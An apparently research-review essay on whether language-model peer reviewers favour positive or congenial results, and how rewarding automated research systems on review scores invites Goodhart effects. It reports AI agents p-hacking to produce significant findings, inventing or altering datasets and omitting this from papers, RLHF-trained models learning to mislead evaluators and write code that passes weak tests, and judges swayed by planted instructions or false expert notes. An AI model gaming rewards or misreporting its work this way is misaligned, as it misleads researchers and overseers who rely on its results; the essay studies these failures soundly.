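Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, came closest to a matched-manuscript experiment on a model. They wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one was clearly better than the other, for example because it included an additional result but was otherwise identical. They asked GPT-4 to choose the better abstract in each pair. It chose wrongly in six pairs, and Liu and Shah attributed one of those errors to a bias towards positive results. In other pairs, GPT-4 was misled by bombastic language, the name of an algorithm, or an instruction planted in the text.

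Because Liu and Shah built each pair to have a right answer, a wrong choice is plainly a mistake, whereas a low rating from one of Mahoney's behaviourists might not be. But one pair is very little evidence. Random guessing would get any particular pair wrong half the time, and at least six of the ten wrong more than a third of the time. GPT-4 also handled a null result correctly in another pair, identifying one abstract's misinterpretation of it.

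GPT-4 is also several generations old. No matched test of a newer model is known, so it remains an open question whether current models prefer significant results, and their high scores don't help to answer it. There is even less evidence on whether models favour congenial conclusions, since neither Liu and Shah nor later researchers who studied model reviewers' other habits gave a model two versions of a finding with opposite political implications.

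### Wording that often comes with a null result

Authors tend to write cautiously about null results, and the caution alone could lower their scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote papers in more confident language without changing the scientific content. Model reviewers substantially preferred the confident versions, and the change in score was often enough to move a paper from rejection to acceptance.

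An author who writes "we found no evidence that the programme raised scores" is following good statistical advice, because a null result doesn't show that an effect is absent. A model that gives lower scores to cautious wording would penalise this correct statement even if the result itself had no effect on its scores. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of the result, an experimenter would need four versions of a paper, with a positive and a null result each written up both confidently and cautiously.

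Numbers have a smaller effect. In Al-Amodi's bachelor's thesis, *Surface or Substance?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored conference abstracts from 1 to 100. Removing exact figures and claims about scale lowered scores by 2.0 points on average (p = 0.002), and adding plausible ones to abstracts that had none raised scores by 1.6 points (p = 0.034).

Al-Amodi treats the scientific content as unchanged, but a reader learns more from "accuracy rose by 23%" than from "accuracy rose", so some of the difference is reasonable. The thesis also concerns only whether numbers appear, and an abstract can report a null result with as many numbers as a positive one. Authors who want a fair assessment from such a model have reason to include them.

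### Reversed results that models overlook

A reviewer can only react to a result it has detected. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026 and had two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with a prompt to check claims against the results, tables and figures.

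These rates are low, but Emerson's referees also missed more than four fifths of the errors planted in the antibiotic trial. The errors and the field were different, however.

In some manuscripts, Alharbi reversed the direction of an effect, so that the text described accuracy getting worse as a network got deeper while the tables showed it improving. Neither model caught this with the ordinary prompt. In others, Alharbi made a statistical claim contradict itself, as in "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". The models caught these errors most often. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of them, and Qwen found 28% without the paper's figures and 17% with them.

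So the models sometimes detected a contradiction within one sentence, but they missed a reversed trend that could be found only by comparing the sentence with the rest of the paper. If authors describe a null result as a success, reviewers like these will probably accept the description. Alharbi also planted errors of this sort, such as changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods", and the models caught these less often than the faulty p-values.

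An experimenter who tests models with matched manuscripts that differ only in their tables might find no preference because the model didn't detect the changed result. The models could often detect that a p-value of 0.08 doesn't support a claim of significance, but that is a matter of arithmetic and doesn't mean they are biased against nonsignificant results.

Alharbi's models gave higher scores and found fewer errors when they could see a paper's figures, much as Emerson's referees did when they read the positive version. Alharbi's manuscripts didn't come in positive and null versions, so the audit didn't test whether a positive result would have the same effect on models. Both models are also older than the best current ones, which may well catch more errors.

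### Papers about risk, bias and limitations

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, examined critical papers as part of a simulation of academic publishing. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had a language model write another 100 from the same keywords. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then played every role in the review process, including three referees and the area chair who sums up their reports. Papers with an average score of at least 6 were accepted. Li and colleagues had a model revise the rest in line with the reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in all.

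In the first round, 49% of the human-written papers and 78% of the model-written papers passed. By the third round, every model-written paper had passed. After the sixth, 5% of the human-written papers had still not passed.

The low-scoring human-written papers were disproportionately about subjects such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). Li and colleagues counted the negative keywords in each abstract and found that human-written papers with more of them scored lower. They concluded that model reviewers are averse to critical statements.

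This is a correlation across different papers, and Li and colleagues didn't test more and less critical versions of the same paper, so papers about risk may have scored lower for some other reason. Among the model-written papers, scores instead rose with the number of negative keywords. Li and colleagues suggest that tone explains both patterns, because model-written abstracts keep a positive tone even when they discuss risks. But they also report that, in the human abstracts, the sentiment score rose with the number of negative keywords while review scores fell. If a higher sentiment score means a more positive tone, tone can't be the whole explanation.

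To compare the model with human judgement, the researchers looked up the real ICLR reviews of the papers that never passed the model's review. Human reviewers had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them in 2024. The check covers at most five papers, and a 5 is weak support, but it does show that the model could keep rejecting a paper the conference had accepted.

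A paper on a critical subject can still report a positive result, such as an attack that defeats a safety filter nine times out of ten. Ye and colleagues (2024), whom Li and colleagues cite, found that models put too much weight on limitations stated in the manuscript. This is more likely to hurt papers with null results, because they usually have to discuss why the study might have missed an effect.

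In Li and colleagues' simulation, the reviewer scored model-written papers an average of 0.28 points higher than human-written ones. A preference for positive results may have contributed, though Li and colleagues don't pursue this possibility. To save time, the writing model predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. If it predicted success more often than real experiments succeed, the reviewer may have been rewarding good results. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to writing style, and they have some evidence for this. Letting a model polish 40% of a human paper's text raised its score by almost as much, from 5.69 to 5.94. Style could therefore account for most of the gap, though the simulation can't rule out a contribution from the invented results.

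### Judges that can check the evidence

Language models also grade the work of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. Some can run code or query a database to check whether the agent succeeded. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether these checks protect the models from suggestion.

Each judge first decided whether an agent had completed its task, using the majority verdict of three attempts. It then repeated this with an unsupported claim added to its instructions that an expert had reviewed the agent's work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this addition led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts.

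In one case the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as instructed, and then failed the agent anyway. The two Claude judges did the same kind of thing in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, stating the right conclusion before overriding it.

Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but deference to authority seems a better description. Referees with a confirmation preference favour results that match their own beliefs, and these judges had reached the opposite view by themselves before they saw the note. The closest parallel among the human experiments is Chopra's, in which economists read an expert forecast that they didn't necessarily share.

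Some deference is reasonable, since an expert may have seen something the judge missed. The note overturned Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts less often when they were correct (18%) than when they were wrong (30%). A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the harmful reversals to 5%, but it also cut the helpful ones to 12%.

More checking didn't obviously help. The longer the Claude judges investigated, the more often the note overturned their correct verdicts. (Difficult cases could explain this, because they take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt.)

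Unlike a referee, a judge of this kind has a question with a definite answer and the means to find it. Brown and colleagues suspect that judges are harder to sway when the work is easier to verify, though they didn't measure this directly. If they are right, a model refereeing a paper could be easier to sway than these judges, because it usually can't rerun the experiment. An editor who shows a model one referee's report before asking for its opinion would risk swaying that opinion. But the study doesn't estimate how strongly a model favours results that fit its own beliefs.

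### Whether models expect experiments to succeed

The most developed explanation for why language models might favour positive results is their training data. Lee argues that models trained on a literature with few null results acquire a distorted picture in which most experiments succeed. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, also lists a preference for positive outcomes among the biases that models inherit from their training data.

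Bayes' rule shows how this could affect a review. Suppose a model gives a psychology study a 70% chance of being sound and expects half of unsound studies to support their hypothesis. If it expects 96% of sound studies to support theirs, as ordinary psychology articles do, a null result lowers the study's chance of being sound to 16%. If it expects 44%, the rate in registered reports, a null result raises the chance slightly, to 72%. A model could therefore reason correctly and still mark down null results, because it had learned from published studies to expect too few of them.

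Lee has no data on whether models expect too much success, but proposes a test. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, give a model only what was known at the start of each, and ask it for the probability of success. If the training-data explanation is right, the model should be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

The nearest existing evidence points the other way. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The models saw up to 16 related results and estimated the probability that a further, unseen result supported the hypothesis. The true rate of support was 50%, but the study's two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave probabilities that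 were too low.

This counts against a general optimism about experiments, but it isn't the test Lee proposes. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half would be supported. In a real laboratory, a low starting estimate might be sensible, because most drugs presumably don't affect most genes. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their estimates only modestly. Researchers running a clinical trial or psychology study have usually picked a hypothesis they believe in, and a model might still overestimate how often such hypotheses are supported.

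Igoe and colleagues also tracked how the models' estimates changed as evidence came in. On average, every model became less confident after a contrary result and barely changed its estimate after an inconclusive one. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed their estimates by more than the results justified, which is the opposite mistake to ignoring unwelcome evidence. However, these estimates concern hypotheses and don't show how a model would judge a paper, since it could fully accept a null result and still rate it as not worth publishing.

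Lee also cites Toniato and colleagues (2025), who improved a model's predictions of chemical reactions by including failed reactions in its training. This is good evidence that models can learn from failures, but it doesn't show whether a model that has seen few of them will give a lower score to a paper with null results.

### Training to please and imitation of referees

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer agreeable answers. Models can then learn to side with whoever they are talking to, a tendency called sycophancy. Brown and colleagues think their judges' deference to the expert resembles sycophancy. The two Claude judges deferred more than the two smaller, openly available models, but with only four judges, Brown and colleagues couldn't tell whether greater ability or model family explained the difference.

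Sycophancy might explain high scores if the model tries to please the author. It doesn't by itself explain why a positive paper would do better than a null one, because authors want their papers accepted either way, but it could if the prompt revealed which result the user hoped for. Sycophancy is also hard to reconcile with another of Brown's findings. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false note claiming success, whereas a judge that was simply eager to approve would have shown the reverse.

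A third possible cause is imitation. Some developers, including CycleResearcher's, train reviewer models on human reviews. If those reviews gave null results lower scores, a model that learned to predict them accurately would do the same. It is hard to say how much this has happened in general-purpose models. In Fichtl and colleagues' comparison, Llama 4's and Qwen3's scores were so unlike the human ones that close imitation of referees seems unlikely. GPT-5's scores were closer, but it could have matched referees by recognising good papers rather than by copying their preferences about results. A direct test would be to give the same model the positive and null versions of a paper before and after training on human reviews. If imitation is the cause, the gap between the two versions' scores should widen after training.

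## How a reward based on review scores favours pleasing conclusions

A referee's preference for certain results affects one paper at a time, but it could affect everything a research system produces if developers use review scores as the system's reward. CycleResearcher uses review scores this way, and *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* describes the process as a closed loop of research, review and refinement.

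### From referees' preferences to a system's habits

The argument that this will cause trouble is short:

1. Referees give higher scores to sounder papers, but also to papers with pleasing results, even when the papers are equally sound.
2. Developers reward a research system for its scores.
3. A pleasing result is sometimes cheaper to produce than a sounder study.
4. So training will sometimes move the system's effort from soundness to pleasing results.

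A result can please referees because it is statistically significant, because they expected it, or because it suits their values. The experiments on referees support the claim about scores, though the evidence is weaker for political values than for significance. The claim about the time needed to produce another result is the easiest to dispute, because that time varies by field. A program can run another analysis of an existing dataset in seconds, while another clinical trial takes years.

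The argument also depends on which drafts the system already produces. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, roughly, training a system on people's ratings makes any trait of its output more common when that trait is over-represented among the high-scoring outputs it already produces. So it isn't enough that referees prefer the positive version of an otherwise identical paper. If the system's positive drafts were also sloppier, and referees took off more for the sloppiness than they added for the result, training would make positive drafts rarer. And a system that already reports success in nearly every draft can't move much further in that direction.

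Developers get a similar result if they pick the highest-scoring of several drafts without changing the system. Suppose half the drafts report a positive result, all are equally sound, and positive ones score 0.4 standard deviations higher on average, about the gap in Emerson's methods scores. If scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 10 drafts will be positive about 65% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 73% of the time.

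### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them to control something. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the authorities tried to exterminate rats by paying a bounty for their tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

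A positive result can be a reasonable sign of a good study, because a careful team with a large sample is more likely to detect a real effect. But making the result positive doesn't improve the study. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this problem "causal Goodhart" and uses answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model that learns to predict quality may score longer answers higher, and a system trained to raise those scores will write longer answers that are no better.

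Even if referees had no preference for particular results, the top-scoring papers would be less sound than their scores suggest, because some owe their scores to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this "regressional Goodhart" and compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best.

The harm from rewarding a score depends on how far the score can depart from what it is supposed to measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score among the top scorers goes with less of the goal. A fixed bonus for reaching p ≤ 0.05 would therefore do limited damage. Review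 scores would be much more dangerous to reward if a spectacular false claim could raise them more than any improvement in method.

### What a positive result is worth

In Emerson's experiment, changing only the result of the antibiotic trial raised the share of referees who recommended publication from 80.0% to 97.3%. Suppose a system's reward is that share, and every hypothesis it tests is false. If it runs one test at the 5% level and reports whatever it finds, its expected reward is 0.05 × 97.3 + 0.95 × 80.0, or 80.9%.

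Now suppose it runs 20 independent tests. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it reports only a positive result when it gets one, and a null result otherwise, its expected reward rises to about 91%. It earns this higher reward without discovering anything, and its papers are more likely to be wrong.

| What the system does | Chance of a positive result | Expected share of referees recommending publication |
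|---|---|---|
| Tests one false hypothesis | 5% | 80.9% |
| Tests one hypothesis with an even chance of being true, at 80% power | 42.5% | 87.4% |
| Tests 20 false hypotheses and reports the best result | 64% | 91.1% |
| Tests one true hypothesis, at 80% power | 80% | 93.8% |
| Invents a positive result | 100% | 97.3% |

The gain would be larger at a stricter journal. If an editor required two favourable reports, running 20 tests instead of one would raise the chance of acceptance from about 53% to 80%. This calculation uses the preliminary figures that Science News gave for *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% and 71%.

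A pleasing result may also weaken the reward for removing errors. Emerson's referees reported about 17% of the five planted errors in the null version and 8% in the positive one. If each reported error lowered a paper's score by 10 percentage points, correcting all five would raise the score by 8.5 points for the null version but only 4.1 for the positive one. A system with a positive result would therefore gain about half as much from careful checking. Correcting all five errors in the null version would raise the score as much as changing the result only if each reported error lowered it by more than 20 points. These estimates assume that errors the referees didn't report had no effect on the score.

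### Ways to get a pleasing result

A system could raise its share of pleasing results in several ways, some obvious to readers and others undetectable from the paper.

Choosing safe questions is the most visible strategy. A system that only tests whether practice improves performance on a task will nearly always be right, and anyone can see from the title what it is doing. This involves no deception, and at 80% power it brings a higher reward than running 20 tests of false hypotheses. But readers learn very little from such papers, and referees who care about importance can mark them down, which limits the reward.

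A reader can spot favourable framing by comparing the text with the tables. An author can lead with the one subgroup that improved, or call a null result "promising". Authors often do this without meaning to mislead anyone, and a system could learn to do the same simply because confident drafts score better.

Flexible analysis is harder to spot, because a reader needs the data and a record of what the researchers tried. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated 12 ways of turning a nonsignificant result into a significant one when no effect exists. Choosing among 10 unrelated outcomes raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 40%, and larger samples didn't lower it. Combining methods brought diminishing returns, because all of them worked on the same data. Trying different ways of excluding outliers gave a false-positive rate of 15% by itself, but added only 3.5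 percentage points after three other methods had failed.

Flexible analysis doesn't require bad intentions. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that there is usually more than one reasonable way to analyse a dataset, and that researchers can sincerely persuade themselves that the one that worked was the right one. When choosing plausible settings, they assumed that researchers don't write a script to search through the options, but an automated research system may do that. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that the problem is returning in research that relies on language models, and that existing safeguards don't transfer easily.

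Readers can't detect the selective reporting of whole studies from the published paper alone. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* models a researcher who runs slight variations of an experiment until one gives a significant result, then publishes only that one. She may honestly think that the earlier versions failed for technical reasons. With an automated system, the same selection can happen without anyone having to explain away the earlier results. If developers generate 20 manuscripts and keep only the one with the highest score, they have reported selectively, even though each manuscript can be an honest account of its own study.

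Invented data can be the hardest to detect, because a competent fabrication looks like a real result. It is also the easiest route if nobody checks. A human scientist who invents data intends to deceive. It's less clear how to describe a language model, which can, without planning to mislead the reader, write down a plausible number for an experiment it never ran.

### How habits can spread without intent

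Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a model of 100 competing laboratories that never cheat. Each laboratory has a level of effort, and higher effort reduces false positives but slows its work. In the simplest version, journals publish every positive result and no negative ones, and new laboratories tend to copy the methods of those that have published most.

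The laboratories start out detecting 80% of true effects and wrongly supporting 5% of false hypotheses, and only a tenth of the hypotheses they test are true. If one laboratory cuts its effort to the minimum but still detects 80% of true effects, then by the model's equations it wrongly supports 67% of false hypotheses. It gets a positive result from 68% of its studies instead of 12.5%, and it starts studies 1.6 times as often. It therefore publishes nearly nine times as many papers, but 88% of its findings are false, up from 36%.

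When Smaldino and McElreath let effort change over time, it fell, and false discoveries became more common. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it. They also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 24%, with no sign of improvement. This fits their account, though they acknowledge that the evidence isn't conclusive.

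Training on review scores could change a research system in the same way that copying changes these laboratories, and much faster. But the pressure should be weaker than in the model, where a negative result gets no reward, because four fifths of Emerson's referees recommended publishing the null version.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence. The researchers had a model answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained it on a reward that imitated human judgements, then gave people three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6.0 percentage points but barely made the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

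The model had learned to defend wrong answers by choosing evidence selectively or making it up. In a similar experiment on programming, evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two such tests. It learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. The researchers had not designed either reward to encourage deception.

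These models were small, even for 2024, and referees have far more than three minutes. But the evaluators could look up the answer in the passage or run the program, and referees can rarely do anything equivalent. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can increase approval without increasing accuracy. It didn't test whether evaluators favoured particular conclusions.

### Learning what referees believe

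A system can exploit referees' preference for significant results without knowing anything about a field, since p ≤ 0.05 looks the same in every field. It has to learn what the referees believe before it can exploit their preference for results that confirm those beliefs.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective evaluation gives workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who wants to estimate some quantity whose true value nobody will ever learn. The boss can only reward an employee for coming close to the boss's own rough estimate. This encourages careful work, because two good estimates tend to be close together, but it also rewards the employee for finding out what the boss thinks. A referee who scores a paper on songbird navigation is in much the same position, and a system that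 has read her publications can guess her estimate fairly well.

If referees are right about nine questions in ten, a system that always agrees with them will be too. Its record will look good, but it will be wrong on the questions that referees get wrong, where new research was most needed. The system will also score higher by repeating an error that the whole field shares than by correcting it.

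Such errors are also harder to notice later, because findings that a system has fitted to a shared belief all agree and so look like successful replications. By contrast, chance findings that authors publish because they are statistically significant sometimes contradict each other, which gives researchers a reason to recheck them.

Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, show how a modest preference for candidates who share the evaluator's theory can let a false theory persist. In their model, scientists hold one of two theories for life, train students who hold the same one, and judge each other's students for tenure. Suppose unbiased evaluators would deny tenure to 40% of candidates with the better theory and 50% of those with the worse one. If evaluators adjust these candidates' chances by 10% to favour those who share their theory, the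 better theory still always wins. If the adjustment is 20%, the better theory dies out whenever fewer than about 22% of tenured scientists hold it at the start.

(In the formula, the 10% and 20% change the chance of being denied tenure for candidates with the better theory, and the chance of getting it for the others.)

The model is about careers, and real scientists sometimes change their minds. But it shows that better evidence for telling the theories apart would help. Automated research could supply that evidence cheaply. A reward for agreeing with referees works against this, because it encourages the system to add to the majority's evidence whether or not the majority is right.

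### How well the argument holds up

Referees may become suspicious of too much success. Smaldino and McElreath concede that no real laboratory could get away with supporting every hypothesis it tested. If a paper reports ten independent tests, each with 80% power, all ten should succeed only about 11% of the time even if every hypothesis is true. A referee who knows this has reason to doubt such a paper. But she usually sees one paper at a time, so she would not notice a system that reported one positive result in each of a hundred papers. Psychology's 96% rate of positive results suggests that referees there have not penalised success much.

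Referees can also ask for a second study. *Accumulating evidence across studies* used simulations to show that requiring consistent methods and effects in the same direction across a set of studies protects against false findings. If a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has about a 0.125% chance of passing two with the effect in the same direction. A system would have to try about 820 false hypotheses, instead of 20, to have a 64% chance of a publishable result. Having to test that many would stop most laboratories, though perhaps not a program searching through data that costs little to collect.

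Another objection is that positive results are often a sign of skill. Someone who understands a subject well will test more true hypotheses, so a reward for positive results gives a system a reason to develop that understanding. The table partly supports this, since testing one true hypothesis earns more reward than testing 20 false ones. But 11 tests of false hypotheses earn slightly more than one honest test by a researcher whose hypotheses are true half the time, and 32 earn slightly more than one by a researcher whose hypotheses are always true. Whether the reward encourages understanding or fishing for results depends on which takes less effort. Where a test takes a few seconds of computing, fishing will usually take less effort unless someone keeps count of the tests.

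Review scores are very noisy, which slows learning but does not remove the bias towards pleasing conclusions. Detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations reliably takes about 100 scores of each kind, and a training run can use thousands. Random disagreements between referees average out over that many scores, but a shared preference does not. Similarly, in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, weak evidence only delays acceptance of the better theory when there is no bias, but can prevent it when there is.

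Averaging can make the preference matter more. Suppose referees' scores correlate at 0.30, as recommendations did among Mahoney's referees. If a reward model predicts the average score, removing their disagreement, the spread of scores shrinks to about 55% of its original size. A gap of 0.4 standard deviations then becomes about 0.7. In the earlier example, the best draft of 10 would be positive about 76% of the time instead of 65%. Averaging might also make soundness matter more, but only to the extent that referees agree about it, and Mahoney's referees' methodology scores correlated at just 0.03.

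The most serious objection is to the use of Emerson's figures. Referees recommended even the null version 80% of the time, while the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* accepted only 21.8% of the real manuscripts that Okike and colleagues studied. Only the level of evidence, a grade for the strength of a study's design, significantly predicted acceptance. A system rewarded for acceptance by that journal might have learned to design better studies.

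Smaller preferences can still matter when few papers are accepted. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found an adjusted odds ratio of 1.30, which may be due to chance. At that ratio, a journal that accepts 15% of null papers would accept about 18.7% of positive ones. Running 20 tests of false hypotheses instead of one would then raise the acceptance rate from 15.2% to 17.3%, or 14% more accepted papers for the same number of submissions. With Emerson's figures, the proportional gain is 13%.

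Okike's result is also less reassuring when the reward is a referee's score. If the journal's editors were correcting for their referees' preference, a reward based on the referees' scores, or on a model's imitation of them, would include the preference without the editors' correction.

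## What automated research systems do when review scores select their output

CycleResearcher writes machine-learning papers and learns from the scores of simulated referees. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, had it invent its experimental results, because running real experiments would have slowed the training. That makes it a good place to look for a drift towards pleasing results, because it can invent those as easily as any others. They disclose that the results are invented and warn against using language models to write papers.

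### Scores as a reward and as a filter

Weng and colleagues trained a reviewer model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of about 4,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, and a writing model on about 12,700 accepted papers. The writing model then wrote three papers from each of many reading lists. CycleReviewer scored all three, and the researchers trained the writing model to write more like the highest-scoring paper and less like the lowest. They repeated this over several rounds.

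This reward raised the average score CycleReviewer gave from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10. Using the scores as a filter had a much larger effect. When the system wrote 100 papers and kept the highest-scoring one, the average rose to 7.02, well above the 5.69 CycleReviewer gave to accepted conference papers. But three human experts, who each read ten of the selected papers, gave them an average of only 4.8. Human referees had given real ICLR submissions about 5.5 and accepted ones 6.4.

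CycleReviewer gave accepted papers lower scores than people did, but it scored papers selected for its approval more than two points higher than people did. It had looked like a good reviewer in ordinary tests, where its scores for human-written papers were closer to the other referees' average than a single referee's score was. Its scores became a poor guide once they were used to select papers, as Goodhart's law would predict. The experts didn't rate any unselected papers, so the selection may have improved the papers a little or not at all.

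CycleReviewer gave the system's unselected papers 2.71 out of 4 for soundness, close to the 2.83 it gave accepted papers, even though none of the experiments had been run. Weng and colleagues didn't report how often the papers reported positive results before and after training, so nobody can tell whether the reward changed their conclusions. The writing model was trained on accepted papers, so nearly all its drafts may have reported positive results even before the reward was applied.

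*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* describes two later systems, Remor and ReviewRL, that instead use rewards to train models to write better reviews.

### Higher scores for the same work

A system can also raise its score without changing its results. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 submissions with no new experiments. Model reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the edits were stylistic, though a few added interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

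One rewrite raised review scores by nearly twice as much as CycleResearcher gained from training on its reward, though the reviewers and papers were different. So when a system's scores rise during training, it may simply have learned to write in a way that model reviewers like. This could even delay a drift towards positive conclusions, if changing the wording is an easier way to get the same score.

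The rewriting may also raise scores from models more than scores from people. Baumann and colleagues found that model reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. A system that learns to score well with one model will probably score well with others, but this is little reason to expect high scores from human referees.

### Scores that steer the search

Other systems run real experiments and use scores to decide which ones to develop or report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Agent Laboratory scores each finished experiment from 0 to 1 and builds on the best. AI Scientist-v2 explores a branching tree of experiments and picks the most promising of several candidates. The scores come from the systems' own judges rather than referees, but they similarly affect which studies reach readers.

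Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model to training data, compare versions of it on validation data, and use a separate test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the final version works. If they choose a version because it did well on the test set, the estimate partly reflects luck. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from each system. Each project had five candidate studies, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked the judges to choose again.

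| Candidate chosen | AI Scientist-v2, original results | AI Scientist-v2, test results reversed | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Both judges favoured good test results, and AI Scientist-v2's judge did so much more strongly. This is a form of selective reporting, but it would have done little harm here because the test set had 10,000 examples. If five candidates were equally good and right about 80% of the time, reporting the luckiest would exaggerate its accuracy by only about half a percentage point. A system that tries hundreds of candidates on a small test set would exaggerate accuracy much more.

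Some of the systems' questionable choices did not make their results look better. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test data so that one measure would give a worse score. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse score. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between an analyst who fails to find the truth and one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Agent Laboratory's choice of measure looks more like poor judgement than an attempt to get a better result.

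AI Scientist-v2 produced more worrying results when some of the data had wrong labels. The errors should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%, but in four of 20 runs the system reported between 97% and 100%. Luo and colleagues found that it had often made up its own dataset or used only part of the one provided, and that the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. They suspect that the system's internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores.

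A reviewer who sees only the paper has little chance of penalising such choices. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect selective reporting from the papers alone, it caught 32% of the cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the papers without the problem. When the model was also given the research system's logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

Systems can also filter ideas before they run any experiments. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) write in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that current filters rely on models' opinions of how novel or exciting an idea is. They instead trained a small model to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark, a standard test of performance. The model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. This filter also favours positive results,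 but by choosing ideas that are more likely to work. It would still pass over an idea that will probably fail, even if researchers would learn a lot from the failure.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Language models that write and run code can now do much of a statistical analysis themselves, and in 2026 several groups tested whether these agents search for significant results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents' rates of reporting a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%. A single test chosen in advance would have given a significant result 5% of the time. A researcher would have to report the best of about 15 independent tests to reach 54%, and the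 best of about 76 to reach 98%.

The request partly explains this, since an agent that finds nothing can't easily supply a compelling finding. But the agents behaved less consistently on real data. Gunsilius and colleagues reran agents on random parts of a dataset and checked whether they chose the same analysis more often when its p-value looked good. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result was favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's own account of how it worked is therefore poor evidence that it didn't select an analysis for its result.

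An agent can also change its conclusion without changing its estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents had to choose whichever of several defensible approaches gave the result closest to a hypothesis that predicted a negative effect. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, but its verdict on the hypothesis reversed. A second agent's estimates changed even less, but in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1, it adopted a rule that would count the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significant. Researchers who looked only at p-values would miss most of these changes.

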